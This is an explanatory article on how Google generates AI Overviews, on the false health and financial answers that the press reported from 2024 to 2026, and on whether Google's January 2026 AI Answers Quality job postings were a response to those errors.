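# Google's January 2026 hiring of engineers for the quality of AI Overviews

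## How does Google produce an AI Overview?

An AI Overview is a short text, with links to web pages, that Google shows above the ordinary results for some searches. Google generates the text with Gemini, its own family of large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on text to predict what comes next. In January 2026 the press reported that Google was recruiting software engineers for AI Answers Quality, a team that works on these summaries, and linked the recruitment to false answers that users had seen in Search. The problems these engineers can fix depend on how an overview is produced, and Google has publicly described much of that process.

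Google first tried AI Overviews on volunteers in Search Labs, its programme for experimental features, and released it to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, trace its spread from seven countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025. More than a billion people were using it by March 2025, according to Google's public explainer, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). By May 2026 it had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to *I/O 2026* (2026), a speech by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at the company's developer conference. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026) still gave that figure in October. The figure of "over 2 billion" in many articles dates from July 2025.

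These figures count people and don't measure how many overviews each person reads or whether anyone wanted one. The summary appears during an ordinary search, and Xu and colleagues point out that many readers may not realise a machine wrote it. Search volume is known only from an estimate of about 14 billion queries a day in *Google Search*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, a US organisation that rates media and technology for families. At that volume, a fault affecting one query in a million would affect 14,000 queries a day.

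AI Mode is a separate conversational search, in which AI writes the whole response and the user can ask follow-up questions. It began in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers, and people had to click to enter it. Google warned then that AI Mode and AI Overviews would often give different responses and links for the same query, because AI Mode ran on more advanced models. In July 2026, however, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had recently joined the two into "one seamless Search experience". *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reported that in November Google made this new model the default in AI Mode and began to use it for the hardest AI Overview questions as well. An error in AI Mode is therefore some evidence about AI Overviews, but they remain different products, and it matters which one a complaint concerns.

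A chatbot can answer a question without looking anything up, using only the patterns its LLM learned from an enormous body of text during training. An answer produced this way isn't based on any particular page. For an AI Overview, Google first searches for pages and gives the model parts of them to write from. Finding that material is called retrieval, basing the text on it is called grounding, and engineers call the combination retrieval-augmented generation. Many chatbots now search the web and use this method too.

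### One query, stage by stage

Google's 2025 explainer covers the decision whether to show an overview. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a November 2026 documentation page for website owners, covers the later stages. Schwartz (2026) quotes that page stage by stage in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*.

Suppose that a pregnant woman reading her blood test result types "normal ferritin level in pregnancy". Ferritin is a protein that stores iron, and a low level in the blood points to low reserves. The web has three relevant pages. A hospital laboratory's table gives normal ranges of 15 to 200 micrograms per litre for women and 30 to 400 for men, with a footnote that the ranges do not apply in pregnancy. According to a maternity guideline, a level below 30 in pregnancy indicates iron deficiency. A parenting magazine's article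 on tiredness and iron in pregnancy gives no figures. The query, pages and numbers are invented.

Google's systems must decide whether to show an overview for this query, which is known as triggering. Google says an overview should add something to what Search already offers, and that Google should have "high confidence in the quality of the responses". It tries to keep overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and they may not appear for breaking news. Google announced extra "triggering refinements" for health queries in May 2024, according to 9to5Google, but did not exclude them. It counts health among the subjects it calls "Your Money or Your Life", where it sets a higher bar for sources and often adds advice to consult an expert. Xu and colleagues found that queries phrased as questions triggered overviews far more often than others, so the woman might get a list of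 links for her four keywords but a written answer for "what is a normal ferritin level in pregnancy?". It would be a triggering error to show an overview that confidently gives a range, because the right response depends on her laboratory and her stage of pregnancy.

If the query passes, Google looks at the ranked results from its index, the store of web pages that its crawlers have collected. Ranking rests on signals, which are measured properties of a page or query, such as topic and freshness. According to the documentation, the systems then check that the ranked results are relevant to the query. There may be no good page to find. Google calls searches on which the web has little reliable material "data voids", and says that it has tried to limit overviews on them. Even when a good page exists, others may outrank it. The laboratory table matches "normal ferritin level" very well and the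 magazine matches "pregnancy" very well, so both may rank above the guideline, which is the only page that answers the question. The guideline's publisher may also have barred it from serving as source material for Google's AI features, which EconoTimes reported that website owners everywhere have been able to do since August 2026.

The model then receives snippets, short excerpts from the relevant pages, as the basis for the overview. A program might pick the wrong excerpt, such as the row for men in the laboratory's table. It might also pick the correct row but omit the footnote, so that the model receives "15 to 200" without the warning that the range does not hold in pregnancy. Every word of that second snippet is accurate, but the model cannot recover the missing context from the snippet alone.

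Google may also use query fan-out, in which the model runs one or more related searches, each meant to collect pages on a different part of the question. For the ferritin query these might be "ferritin by trimester" and "iron deficiency in pregnancy threshold". The second would probably bring up the guideline that the original wording missed. Fan-out can also bring in pages on a neighbouring question, such as ferritin after birth, which then compete for space in the answer. Google's 2025 explainer described the technique only under AI Mode, but the November 2026 documentation covers it for AI Overviews too. Google seems to be relying on it more. Stein, vice president of product for Search, announced a new model in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026). Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026) quotes Stein as promising that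 the model's reasoning "supercharges our query fan-out technique" and leads to a broader range of links.

Xu and colleagues issued 55,393 trending queries from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and compared the domains that overviews cited with those on the first page of ordinary results. Of the cited domains, 29.8% did not appear on that first page. The researchers conclude that overviews draw on a source pool and a system of priorities distinct from Google's ranking algorithm. That may be so, but fan-out could produce much the same pattern by running related searches over the same index. The guideline, for example, might rank first for "iron deficiency in pregnancy threshold" and twentieth for what the woman typed. Google describes overviews as backed by "top web results", but those may be the top results for a related search rather than for the user's own query.

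Once the material is assembled, the model writes the overview. Google says in a 2025 explainer that because of grounding, overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" in the way that other LLM products might. A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or has no basis in the model's sources. Grounding makes pure invention less likely because the model has relevant text to work from, but the model can still misread that text. If the guideline says that a level below 30 indicates deficiency, the model might write that a normal level is below 30. It might also combine the laboratory's range with the guideline's threshold into a range that neither page contains, or fill a gap with something learned in training. Google acknowledges in the same explainer that overviews may misinterpret web content or miss context. Better sources would not necessarily prevent these errors. Xu and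 colleagues found that the quality of the sources was largely independent of how faithfully the claims reflected them, which suggests that engineers have to work on the writing as well as the search.

Google then attaches links to pages that support the information, a step it calls corroboration. According to the documentation, this happens after the model has written the response. If the two steps are separate, Google can link a sentence to a page that resembles it instead of the page it came from. For example, the overview might give the guideline's threshold correctly but link it to the magazine article, which discusses iron in pregnancy at length but doesn't include the threshold, so a reader who clicks the link can't confirm the number there.

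Google runs further checks on the answer before displaying it. It can show links as small icons within the text, as grouped cards or as a carousel that the reader expands. To choose among the supporting links, its systems weigh relevance and quality signals against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources. How well a link supports a given sentence is therefore only one of several factors in whether it gets a visible place. Position matters too, because the figure the woman wants is probably in the opening lines. *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google was moving inline links higher in its AI responses in October 2026. But *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in November data, the first inline link fell within the first third of the answer about half the time,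 down from over 75% a few months earlier.

### False, unsupported, or dependent on the wording

The faults described in press coverage of the January hiring are of at least three kinds, which need different tests. The coverage presented contradictory valuations of one startup and dangerous medical advice as examples of one problem.

An answer is false if it does not match the facts. "A normal ferritin level in pregnancy is below 30" is false whatever the overview links to. Checking an answer requires an authority outside the overview, which is easy to find for a date but hard to find for a medical threshold on which laboratories differ. A well-grounded answer can still be false. The model may reproduce the maternity guideline exactly, but if the guideline is ten years old and its publisher has since changed the threshold, the answer can mislead the reader.

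An unsupported claim is a statement that the cited pages contradict or do not contain. Checking for one requires reading those pages, but no medical knowledge. The claim may well be true, as with the correct threshold linked to the magazine article. Xu and colleagues class 11.0% of the claims they checked as unsupported, which is not a rate of false answers, although it is easy to quote as one. They separate claims that conflict with the cited page from the larger group that the page does not address. A conflict suggests a misreading, whereas if the page does not address the claim, the cause may be a badly chosen link or text that the researchers' crawler failed to collect.

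The remaining fault shows only when someone asks the same question in more than one way. The woman's result is 20. She types "is ferritin 20 normal in pregnancy", Google retrieves the laboratory's table, and the overview says that 20 is within the range for women. Her sister types "is ferritin 20 too low in pregnancy", Google retrieves the guideline, and the overview says that the level indicates iron deficiency. Each overview is supported by a page, so a check of the links might pass both, even though they give opposite advice. In 2025 Google listed this pattern among the limits of AI Mode, using the example of "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?", and added that it can occur in Search generally. In partial defence, Google said that people who frame a question differently may want different things. That is reasonable for the iguana questions, since both have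 honest answers, but much less so for questions about a blood test.

Google says that Gemini 4 Hydrogen copes better with typing errors and with several questions at once. Sood (2026), in *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers*, takes this to mean that users can be less careful about phrasing. But understanding a misspelt "feritin" is a different ability from giving both sisters the same verdict on a ferritin level of 20 when they word the question differently. Testing for that consistency also requires repeating each wording several times, because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time.

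### What Google does not publish

Triggering is the most obscure stage. Google names the broad topics on which it holds overviews back, but Xu and colleagues note that it doesn't publish the criteria, the thresholds or a list of the topics affected. It is also unclear when triggering happens. It is hard to be confident in the quality of a response before the response exists, so Google may well make part of the decision after the overview is written. For seven queries, the researchers found the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search" in the code of the results page, hidden from the user. This is consistent with a late decision, but the message could equally have another cause.

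Retrieval, grounding and linking are better documented, but only in outline. In the description of these stages that Schwartz quotes, the only quantity Google gives is "one or more" related searches. Google does not explain there how relevant a page must be to pass, how it cuts snippets or how long they may be, or what the model should do when two snippets disagree. It also does not say whether the model picks the links as it writes or a separate program matches pages to finished sentences.

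This limits what an outsider can learn from a wrong answer. If the woman's overview gives the range for men, she can't tell why, because she sees her query, the text and the links but not the snippets. The program that cut the excerpt may have taken the wrong row, or the model may have had both rows and confused them, and the overview would look the same either way. Google's engineers can presumably inspect the steps in between, and each error would need a different fix.

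## Which false answers were in the news, and how did Google respond?

The public knows only about the wrong answers in AI Overviews that someone noticed and then posted online or took to a reporter, so nobody outside Google can compile a full list. The first large batch appeared in May 2024, within about two weeks after Google announced that everyone in the United States would get the feature.

### May 2024: glue on pizza and a rock a day

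The most famous overview advised adding glue to pizza so that the cheese would stick. By 23 May, social media was full of such examples, according to *Google’s AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza* (Morris, 2024). Sherwood News reported that the glue advice apparently came from an 11-year-old post on Reddit, a discussion site whose content Google pays $60 million a year to use. GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up* describes another overview that recommended eating one rock a day for its nutritional value, a joke from the satirical newspaper The Onion. It also lists an overview that said elephants have two feet and another that said dogs had played in the National Football League.

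Google explained that the rock answer came from a shortage of serious pages on the subject. Practically no one had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread. A geological software company had republished the satirical newspaper article on its own site, which may have made it look like a relevant source. The overview linked to that site, and its answer was false but fully supported by the source. The glue answer similarly came from a joke on a forum. Google also found a small number of overviews that had misinterpreted the language of a page.

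Some of the screenshots were fake. Google said that the dangerous answers circulating about dogs left in cars, smoking during pregnancy and depression had never appeared in Search. Outsiders could not easily check this, because an overview can change or vanish between searches. Sherwood News got an overview saying that running with scissors was fine, but could not reproduce one about the CIA using black highlighters, which would have come from an Onion story. The evidence for the glue and rock answers is firmer, since Google acknowledged both.

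Google said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements. These included better detection of nonsensical queries, so that a question like the one about rocks would get no overview, and limits on satire and humour as source material. Google also restricted the use of user-generated content, such as forum posts, in answers that could offer misleading advice, and restricted when overviews appeared for queries where they had not proved helpful.

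All of these changes either withhold an overview or exclude a kind of source, which can also remove good answers. Google called forums "often a great source of authentic, first-hand information". Someone trying to free a stuck bicycle pedal may well learn more from a forum than from the manufacturer's manual. Google published no figures on how many bad answers the changes prevented or how many good ones they removed.

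Google also said that it works on updates that help broad sets of queries, rather than only fixing them one by one. GZERO Media cites a report by The Verge that Google was removing answers manually, and Google told Sherwood News that it had taken down an overview calling Barack Obama a Muslim because it violated the company's policies. These accounts are compatible, since Google's own post describes both general updates and a process for removing individual responses that break its content policies.

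Google said that overviews violated those policies on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that showed an overview. That rate is very low, but the policies cover only content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited, and an overview can be wrong without being any of these. The answer about the two-footed elephant, for example, presumably would not count as a violation. The figure also includes only the violations that Google found. Google said its tests showed that overviews were on par in accuracy with featured snippets, an older feature that displays key information from web pages, but it gave no accuracy rate for either.

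Google directly acknowledged in 2024 that its overviews needed improvement, when it wrote that "odd, inaccurate or unhelpful AI Overviews certainly did show up". El.kz, a Kazakh news site, still described the hiring in January 2026 as the first time the company had indirectly acknowledged this.

### 2 January 2026: the Guardian's health cases

The false answers that the Guardian, a British newspaper, reported on 2 January 2026 were more dangerous than the advice to put glue on pizza, because a patient would have had no obvious reason to doubt them.

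One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer against eating fatty food. Doctors normally recommend the reverse, and specialists warned that patients who followed the overview might be more likely to die, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). The pancreas makes enzymes that digest fat, and a tumour can reduce or block their supply, so patients often lose weight even when they eat normally. Doctors commonly prescribe the missing enzymes as capsules and encourage a high-calorie diet. Fat has more calories per gram than any other nutrient, so a patient who cuts it out may lose still more weight and become too weak for chemotherapy or surgery.

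The cause of this error is unclear. Low-fat diets are common advice for pancreatitis, an inflammation of the same organ, so the system may have retrieved pages about the wrong disease. Or the model may have applied ordinary healthy-eating advice to people it harms. Either way, the answer would sound like something a doctor might say.

In the liver case, the overview for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*. These details can change what a result means. For example, growing bones release alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme measured in liver panels, so a level that is normal in a teenager may be a warning sign in an adult. Experts told the Guardian that seriously ill people could wrongly conclude that their results were normal and skip follow-up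 appointments.

Vanessa Hebditch, director of communications and policy at the British Liver Trust, a charity, raised two further problems. A liver function test is a collection of different blood tests, and the overview listed them in bold, which made it easy for readers to miss that the numbers might not be the right ones for their test. The overview also failed to warn that someone with serious liver disease can have normal results, so even accurate ranges, adjusted for age and sex, could have misled a patient who needed treatment.

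The investigation also criticised overviews about women's cancer tests and, as Stan Ventures' *Google AI Overviews Found to Deliver Misleading Health Advice* reports, about mental health. Digital Watch's *Concerns raised over Google AI Overviews and health advice* reports that experts worried misleading information could delay diagnosis and treatment. An error about what a test detects can delay care even if the overview gives no explicit advice, because a woman may ignore her symptoms if she thinks a clear result rules out a cancer that the test doesn't detect. An overview that makes a serious mental health symptom sound minor could discourage someone who is still deciding whether to seek help.

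The Guardian began its investigation after health groups, charities and professionals raised concerns, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*. Following up such concerns is a good way to find serious errors, since a liver charity will notice an omission that most readers would miss. It cannot show how common those errors are, because people don't alert newspapers to accurate overviews. Estimating an error rate requires a sample of overviews chosen without regard to whether they are wrong, as Xu and colleagues attempted a few months later. The Guardian's cases therefore do not refute Google's 2024 statement to the BBC that "the vast majority" of overviews provide high-quality information. Even if that is true, so many people use Search that a great many patients could still receive bad advice.

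The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) is an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents. It draws on news coverage of the cases, so it doesn't independently confirm them, and an AI system wrote its summary.

Harm to patients is even harder to count than wrong answers. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI guidance hurts someone, there is no record of it outside the platform, users have no way to report it, and independent researchers cannot measure its consequences. If an overview reassures a man with liver disease and he misses his follow-up, his medical notes will show the missed appointment but probably not the search that led to it.

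### 9 January 2026: one startup, two valuations

Three days after Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Hiring AI Answers & Search Quality Software Engineer* (2026) reported one of the job postings, Tech Newsday's *Google hires engineers to fact-check its AI search answers* (2026) added a financial example to the medical ones. It reported that Google gave a startup's valuation as $4 million for one query and as more than $70 million for another. Neither figure appeared in the pages Google linked.

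This was a single test, and nobody else can repeat it because Tech Newsday does not say who observed it, which startup was involved, how either query was worded or when it took place. The example may have come from BleepingComputer, the technology news site that El.kz credits for the hiring story, but El.kz's version does not mention the example.

The example still shows two faults: the answers contradicted each other, and neither was supported by its links. The contradiction alone does not prove that either figure was invented. A startup's valuation can rise steeply between funding rounds, so both numbers might have been correct at different times. News stories also tend to report the amount a company raised alongside its valuation, and the model could have given one in place of the other. A link to a page containing the number would have let the reader resolve this quickly.

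The figures might have come from pages that Google retrieved but did not link or from the model's training data, or the model might have generated them without any source. Without repeated searches, nobody can tell whether the wording caused the difference.

### 11 January 2026: Google removes two summaries

On 11 January the Guardian reported that Google had removed the overviews for the question about liver blood tests and for a version that asked about "liver function tests". Neither search produced an overview the following Tuesday morning, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). A Google spokesperson told The Independent that the company does not comment on individual removals, but makes "broad improvements" when overviews miss some context and acts under its policies where appropriate. The timing still makes a connection with the investigation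 very likely.

Google's spokesperson said that its internal team of clinicians had reviewed the Guardian's examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate", and that high-quality websites supported it. This may well be true of the liver ranges, but it hardly answers Hebditch, who objected mainly to what the overview left out. A range that exactly matches a hospital's website can still give a patient false reassurance. The statement also leaves unclear how many examples the clinicians defended, and whether the advice on pancreatic cancer was among them.

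Android Authority noted that the removals affected only specific phrases that had been flagged, not health searches as a whole. The Independent reported that slightly different queries about liver function tests (LFTs), such as "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", still produced overviews. Google said it was reviewing these as well. Hebditch called the removals "excellent news" but warned that a potentially misleading overview might still appear if someone asked the question differently.

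Google had stopped overviews from appearing for two queries. Such a narrow change suggests that it had not yet changed what the model would write about liver tests. Blocking a phrase is quick and protects anyone who types it, but patients word their questions in many ways, and someone copying from a laboratory report is quite likely to type the abbreviation. The fix was close to the query-by-query repair that Google had said in 2024 it did not rely on. The broad improvements that its spokesperson mentioned may have followed, but Google gave The Independent no details that would let anyone check.

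### February 2026: warnings below the answer

The Guardian next looked at how Google warns readers that its medical answers may be wrong. Google had said that overviews tell people when to consult an expert or check what they have read. In February, Gregory's Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reported that users saw no disclaimer when Search first showed them medical advice. When one did appear, it was below the overview, in a smaller and lighter font. Google did not deny either point, according to the version of the article in the Irish Examiner.

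The position of the disclaimer matters because overviews are meant to save people from reading further. Someone who checks a liver result against the bold numbers and feels relieved has little reason to look for small print underneath. Moving the disclaimer to the top would help somewhat, but a general reminder to consult a professional would not tell this reader that normal results can accompany serious liver disease, which is the fact most likely to make her keep her appointment. The answer itself would have to include that fact. A disclaimer would help even less with the pancreatic cancer answer, because the advice in it is wrong.

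### July 2026: a fictional company website

A later case resembles the rock answer, but its source is harder to recognise as unreliable. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes finishing a story for ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and suddenly fearing that the reporting had missed something major. Elliott attributes this to an "AI-fueled feedback loop", in which a real company had a fictional website and Google's search engine gave unreliable answers. The telephone numbers listed online for a supposed multinational oil storage company matched those of a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service in the Dallas area and an obstetrics and gynaecology office.

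The limits that Google announced in 2024 were aimed at satire and forum posts, not fake corporate websites. A company's own site is a reasonable source for most questions about the company, and if few other pages discuss the company, there may be nothing to contradict it. Elliott points out that fakes that once took considerable effort can now be made almost instantly. Detecting this fake site meant comparing it with facts recorded elsewhere, such as who else uses its telephone number.

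## What did the postings say, and were they a response to the false answers?

Google advertised an engineering job in AI Answers Quality in December 2025, before the Guardian published its health cases on 2 January 2026. The advertisement is at least as much about answering harder questions as about correcting wrong answers. Search Engine Roundtable, a news site about search engines, reported the hiring on 6 January, and other outlets soon presented it as a reaction to errors like those in the Guardian's cases.

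### The senior job

The advertisement, Google's *Senior Software Engineer, Search, AI Answers Quality* (2025), was for a full-time position in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a base salary of $166,000 to $244,000, plus a bonus, equity and benefits. Applicants needed five years of experience programming in Python, three years of testing, maintaining or launching software, and one year of software design. Google preferred a master's degree or doctorate but would accept practical experience in place of any degree. It did not ask for experience in machine learning or knowledge of medicine or finance, the subjects of the most serious errors reported in the news.

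The engineer would help the team "deliver AI Overviews to users' hard and complicated queries", on the ordinary results page and in AI Mode. Google wrote that it wants to satisfy people's need for information "on anything they ask", give nuanced answers when simple ones are not enough, and show several perspectives when a question is ambiguous. The ferritin query is hard in this sense. A team could pursue this aim by correcting bad overviews, or by producing overviews for queries that previously got only links. The new overviews could also contain errors, so the team could succeed without reducing the number of false answers.

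Google listed five duties:

- Review other developers' code.
- Write and test code.
- Generate "safe and helpful content" for the results page by using the signals that Search already has, building new ones and training the LLMs.
- Improve the AI features on the results page. The work ranges from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples or ratings, to determining whether a summary is appropriate to display. It includes investigating responses "to determine what went wrong" and how to improve quality systematically.
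- Improve measurements and run live experiments, in which a random share of real users gets a changed version of the product. The engineer would also guard against regressions, meaning losses of quality that a change causes in something that worked before, and build autoraters, which are models that grade another model's answers in place of a human rater.

Apart from reviewing and writing code, which almost any software engineer does, the list covers most of the process behind an overview, from the signals and the model to the decision whether to show the result. Google expected the engineer to work closely with its Search Quality engineers, product and design staff, and Google DeepMind, its AI research lab.

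### A junior job with the same date

AnitaB.org's job board for women in technology dates the senior posting 11 December 2025, 26 days before Search Engine Roundtable described it as new. The board gives the same date for Google's *Software Engineer, Search, AI Answers* (2025), a more junior job on the same team, also in Cambridge.

A date on a job board may be the day the board collected the advertisement, so other copies help to check it. On 23 December the job site Teal showed a copy of Google's *Software Engineer, Search, AI Answers* as 12 days old, which also gives 11 December. The date of the senior posting is less certain. By 2 January the job site Jobright had a copy of Google's *Senior Software Engineer, Search, AI Answers Quality* labelled "4 hours ago", but Jobright may have collected it late, or Google may have renewed it. Without AnitaB.org's date, this copy would show only that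 the senior job was online by the day of the Guardian's report.

The two texts share most of their wording, and these are the main differences:

| | Senior posting | Junior posting |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $166,000 to $244,000 | $141,000 to $202,000 |
| Python experience | 5 years | 2 years, or 1 with an advanced degree |
| Answers Google wants | Nuanced when simple ones don't suffice | "Factual, helpful, and nuanced", with links to the best content on the web |
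| Dealing with faults | Investigate responses to find what went wrong | Triage and debug "product or system issues" |
| Autoraters | Build new ones and improve existing ones | Not mentioned |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Named as part of the work | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind | Named as a partner | Not mentioned |

Only the junior posting contains the word "factual". The senior posting contains "accuracy" once, in a list of good practices for reviewing code. Neither posting contains the words "hallucination", "error" or "fact-check".

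The senior posting is more specific about repairing bad answers, though. It involves investigating responses to see what went wrong, which means examining text that the system gave a user or might have given one. The triage in the junior posting may sometimes involve the same work, but Google describes it as covering hardware, networks and service operations, so it would also include a slow server. The difference in seniority probably explains much of this, since a company is more likely to ask an experienced engineer to design a new way of grading answers.

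No dated advertisement by the same team from before 11 December has been found. Google's *Software Engineer, AI Answers, Search Quality* is apparently for the same or a neighbouring team, but it has no date. It lists C++ and two years of experience with data analysis tools as qualifications, so it seems to be a separate vacancy from the junior one. A different team was recruiting earlier. Google's *Technical Lead Software Engineer, LearnX Search, AI Overviews* (2025), dated 5 August, offered $197,000 to $291,000 for someone in New York to lead engineers working on overviews for education, "with a particular focus on quality and machine learning". Google was therefore hiring for the quality of some overviews at least four months before the December postings.

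### How the press described the job

Search Engine Roundtable credited Gagan Ghotra with spotting the senior posting and printed its duties and pay. Its only interpretation, "I guess Google wants to work more on its AI Answer quality?", is about as much as the posting supports.

BleepingComputer went further with the headline *Google Search AI hallucinations push Google to hire "AI Answers Quality" engineers*, which a user shared on the discussion site Lemmy. El.kz, citing BleepingComputer, wrote that Google was hiring engineers "to verify AI answers". On 9 January, Tech Newsday wrote that the engineers would fact-check the answers and called the job listing "an implicit admission that hallucinations and contradictions remain a serious problem". In another version of the article, Tech Newsday left out "implicit admission" but still wrote that Google was "conceding" that its answers were unreliable.

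Company blogs added claims that do not appear in Google's text. TecnetOne wrote that hallucination had "led Google to admit it needs to improve" and that the role was "focused entirely on verifying and enhancing" the answers' reliability. In *Google Search AI Hallucinations*, the software company remio calls the job a new role and describes the engineers as a "human-in-the-loop safety net" who would check claims against the cited sources and "red team" the answers, which means deliberately trying to provoke failures.

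El.kz and Tech Newsday both quote a sentence in which Google describes "reimagining what it means to search for information", and both omit the same comma. They probably copied the sentence from a common source, most likely BleepingComputer, so these articles don't count as several independent readings of the posting.

That sentence is standard text in Google's advertisements for Search jobs. It appears almost word for word in Google's *Software Engineer, Search AI, Search Quality* (2025) and *Senior Software Engineer, ML, Search Intelligence*, which are for other work, so it can't explain why Google wanted engineers for AI Answers Quality. El.kz and Tech Newsday also misjudge the sentence: El.kz introduces it as something Google "explained", and Tech Newsday takes it as Google's way of framing this particular role.

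Google's text does not mention checking answers by hand before users see them, although "fact-check" and "verify" suggest it and some readers understood the news that way. One reply to themachinestops complained that AI is "so not there yet that we need humans to double check". The number of searches also makes such checking implausible. If only one in a hundred of the estimated 14 billion daily searches produced an overview, and a checker spent one minute on each, Google would need about 290,000 people working eight hours every day. It could reuse checked answers when a query came up again, but the hard and complicated queries in the posting are probably among the least likely to repeat.

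In the senior posting, the engineer's work includes "determining if summaries are appropriate to be displayed", which Google lists among improvements to its AI features, alongside fine-tuning the models. The engineer would improve the automatic decision that Search makes for each query, not approve summaries one at a time, so the phrase supports the press's reading less than it might seem to.

The word "verify" is still partly accurate. To investigate what went wrong with an answer, an engineer must first establish that it is wrong, and for the normal range of a liver test or a startup's valuation that means consulting a source. The engineers would presumably do this for a sample of answers after the system had produced them, and use the findings to change the system. TecnetOne gives a similar description, listing investigating inaccurate answers and tuning models for complex questions among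 the tasks. But a reader who saw only the word "fact-check" would expect a person to have reviewed the next medical overview, and might trust it more than it deserves.

"Admission" is an even weaker description. A company that hires someone to improve a product believes the product can be better, which is true of nearly every product. The senior posting also mentions Google's Search Quality engineers, and few people would take that job title as a confession that Google's ordinary results are unreliable. Google is much plainer in its help page for users, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, which warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes".

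### Did the false answers cause the hiring?

BleepingComputer's headline could be wrong about the cause even if every error in the coverage was real. Hallucinations pushed Google to hire only if overviews gave false answers before Google opened the jobs, Google knew about those answers, and the jobs were meant to reduce them. It must also be true that without the false answers, Google would have opened the jobs later or not at all.

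Google knew that overviews could be wrong. Google (2024) acknowledged the glue and rock answers a year and a half before the December postings. The company also had information that outsiders could not see, including user feedback and its own tests.

Google advertised the jobs on 11 December, three weeks before the Guardian's report appeared on 2 January, so the report cannot have prompted the advertisements. The newspaper presumably asked Google for comment before publishing, and Google may have known about some of the cases a little earlier. But it is very unlikely that Google received those questions, decided it needed more engineers, approved the jobs and wrote the advertisements by 11 December. The contradictory startup valuations could have come before or after that date, since Tech Newsday describes the example only as "recent". In any case, one unnamed startup would be a poor reason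 to open two engineering jobs.

The errors of May 2024 are an odd explanation for jobs that opened 19 months later. If the glue answer had pushed Google to hire, the advertisements should have appeared in the summer of 2024. Perhaps some did and have since disappeared from job boards. Google may have set up AI Answers Quality because of those errors, but the team's start date is not public. If so, the errors would explain why the team exists, but not why it wanted two more people in December 2025.

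The team could have existed even without a public embarrassment. According to Google (2024), the company evaluated overviews on samples of typical queries and tested them on a share of search traffic before the 2024 launch, and so before the public saw the advice about glue. That work closely resembles the measurements and live experiments in the December postings.

The postings partly support the idea that the jobs are meant to reduce false answers. Engineers who investigate bad responses, guard against regressions and decide when to withhold a summary should prevent some errors, and an engineer on this team might well have worked on the answers about liver tests. But quality in the postings also includes nuance, helpfulness and several perspectives, and the junior posting adds choosing between lists, images and videos. An engineer could therefore do the job as Google describes it while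 working only on making true answers easier to use.

There is no evidence that the errors influenced Google's decision to hire. The press inferred that they did from the team's name and because Google's errors were in the news when someone spotted the posting. El.kz called the timing "interesting", but it was referring to the timing of the coverage. News sites report very few of Google's job advertisements. Between May 2008 and December 2025, Search Engine Roundtable filed only two stories under its label for Google jobs, one about a spam fighter in 2021 and one about an anti-scraper job in September 2025. Two more stories in January 2026 are therefore poor evidence that Google had changed its hiring that month.

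### Other reasons to hire

The simplest alternative is that an existing team was growing. Google invited applicants to "help the AI Answers Quality team" and to improve its existing autoraters, so the team and its tools were in place before the new engineers arrived. It advertised for two levels of experience on the same day, as a manager might when adding a senior engineer and a less expensive junior one. The team was still recruiting the following June, through Google's *Software Engineer III, AI Answers Quality* (2026), which fits steady growth better than a one-off reaction.

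Google might equally have been replacing people who had left. The advertisements would read the same either way, because the duties would be the same. The simultaneous postings count slightly against this, but it is common enough for two people to leave a large company at around the same time. remio had no basis in the posting for calling the role new. If both jobs were replacements, the team would have ended up no larger than before, and the coverage would have been wrong to see any increase in Google's effort.

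Of the possible explanations for the hiring, the text best supports the expansion of AI in Search. The senior posting mentions AI Mode in the same sentence as the team's central task. Google also advertised around that time for engineers to work on AI in many parts of Search. Google's *Software Engineer, Search AI, Search Quality* (2025), dated 22 December, is for a project in Mountain View, California, to overhaul the whole Search system so that LLMs and machine learning are "core components". Google's *Senior Software Engineer, ML, Search Intelligence*, an undated posting that has since closed, is for an engineer to take charge of technical components within AI Mode.

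The day after its first story, Search Engine Roundtable reported another opening in *Google Hiring Search Intelligence Chief of Staff* (2026). The job, in Mountain View, had a base salary of $214,000 to $302,000. The chief of staff would work directly with Rajan Patel, a vice president of engineering in Search, and help run an organisation of more than 2,000 people. Patel explained on LinkedIn that Search was "changing faster than ever before" and that the new hire would ensure the engineering organisation kept pace. The job description is about removing friction and speeding up decisions in preparation for "an AI-first future", and it doesn't mention wrong answers.

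This is evidence of a broad effort to rebuild Search around AI, and the AI Answers Quality jobs fit that effort. It doesn't rule out errors as part of the reason for the hiring. A company that sends harder questions to an LLM should expect new kinds of mistakes, and hiring people to find them is a sensible part of the expansion. Tech Newsday similarly wrote that Google needed to make overviews more reliable if they were to sit at the top of Search. Google could have reached that conclusion from its own tests, without relying on newspaper reports.

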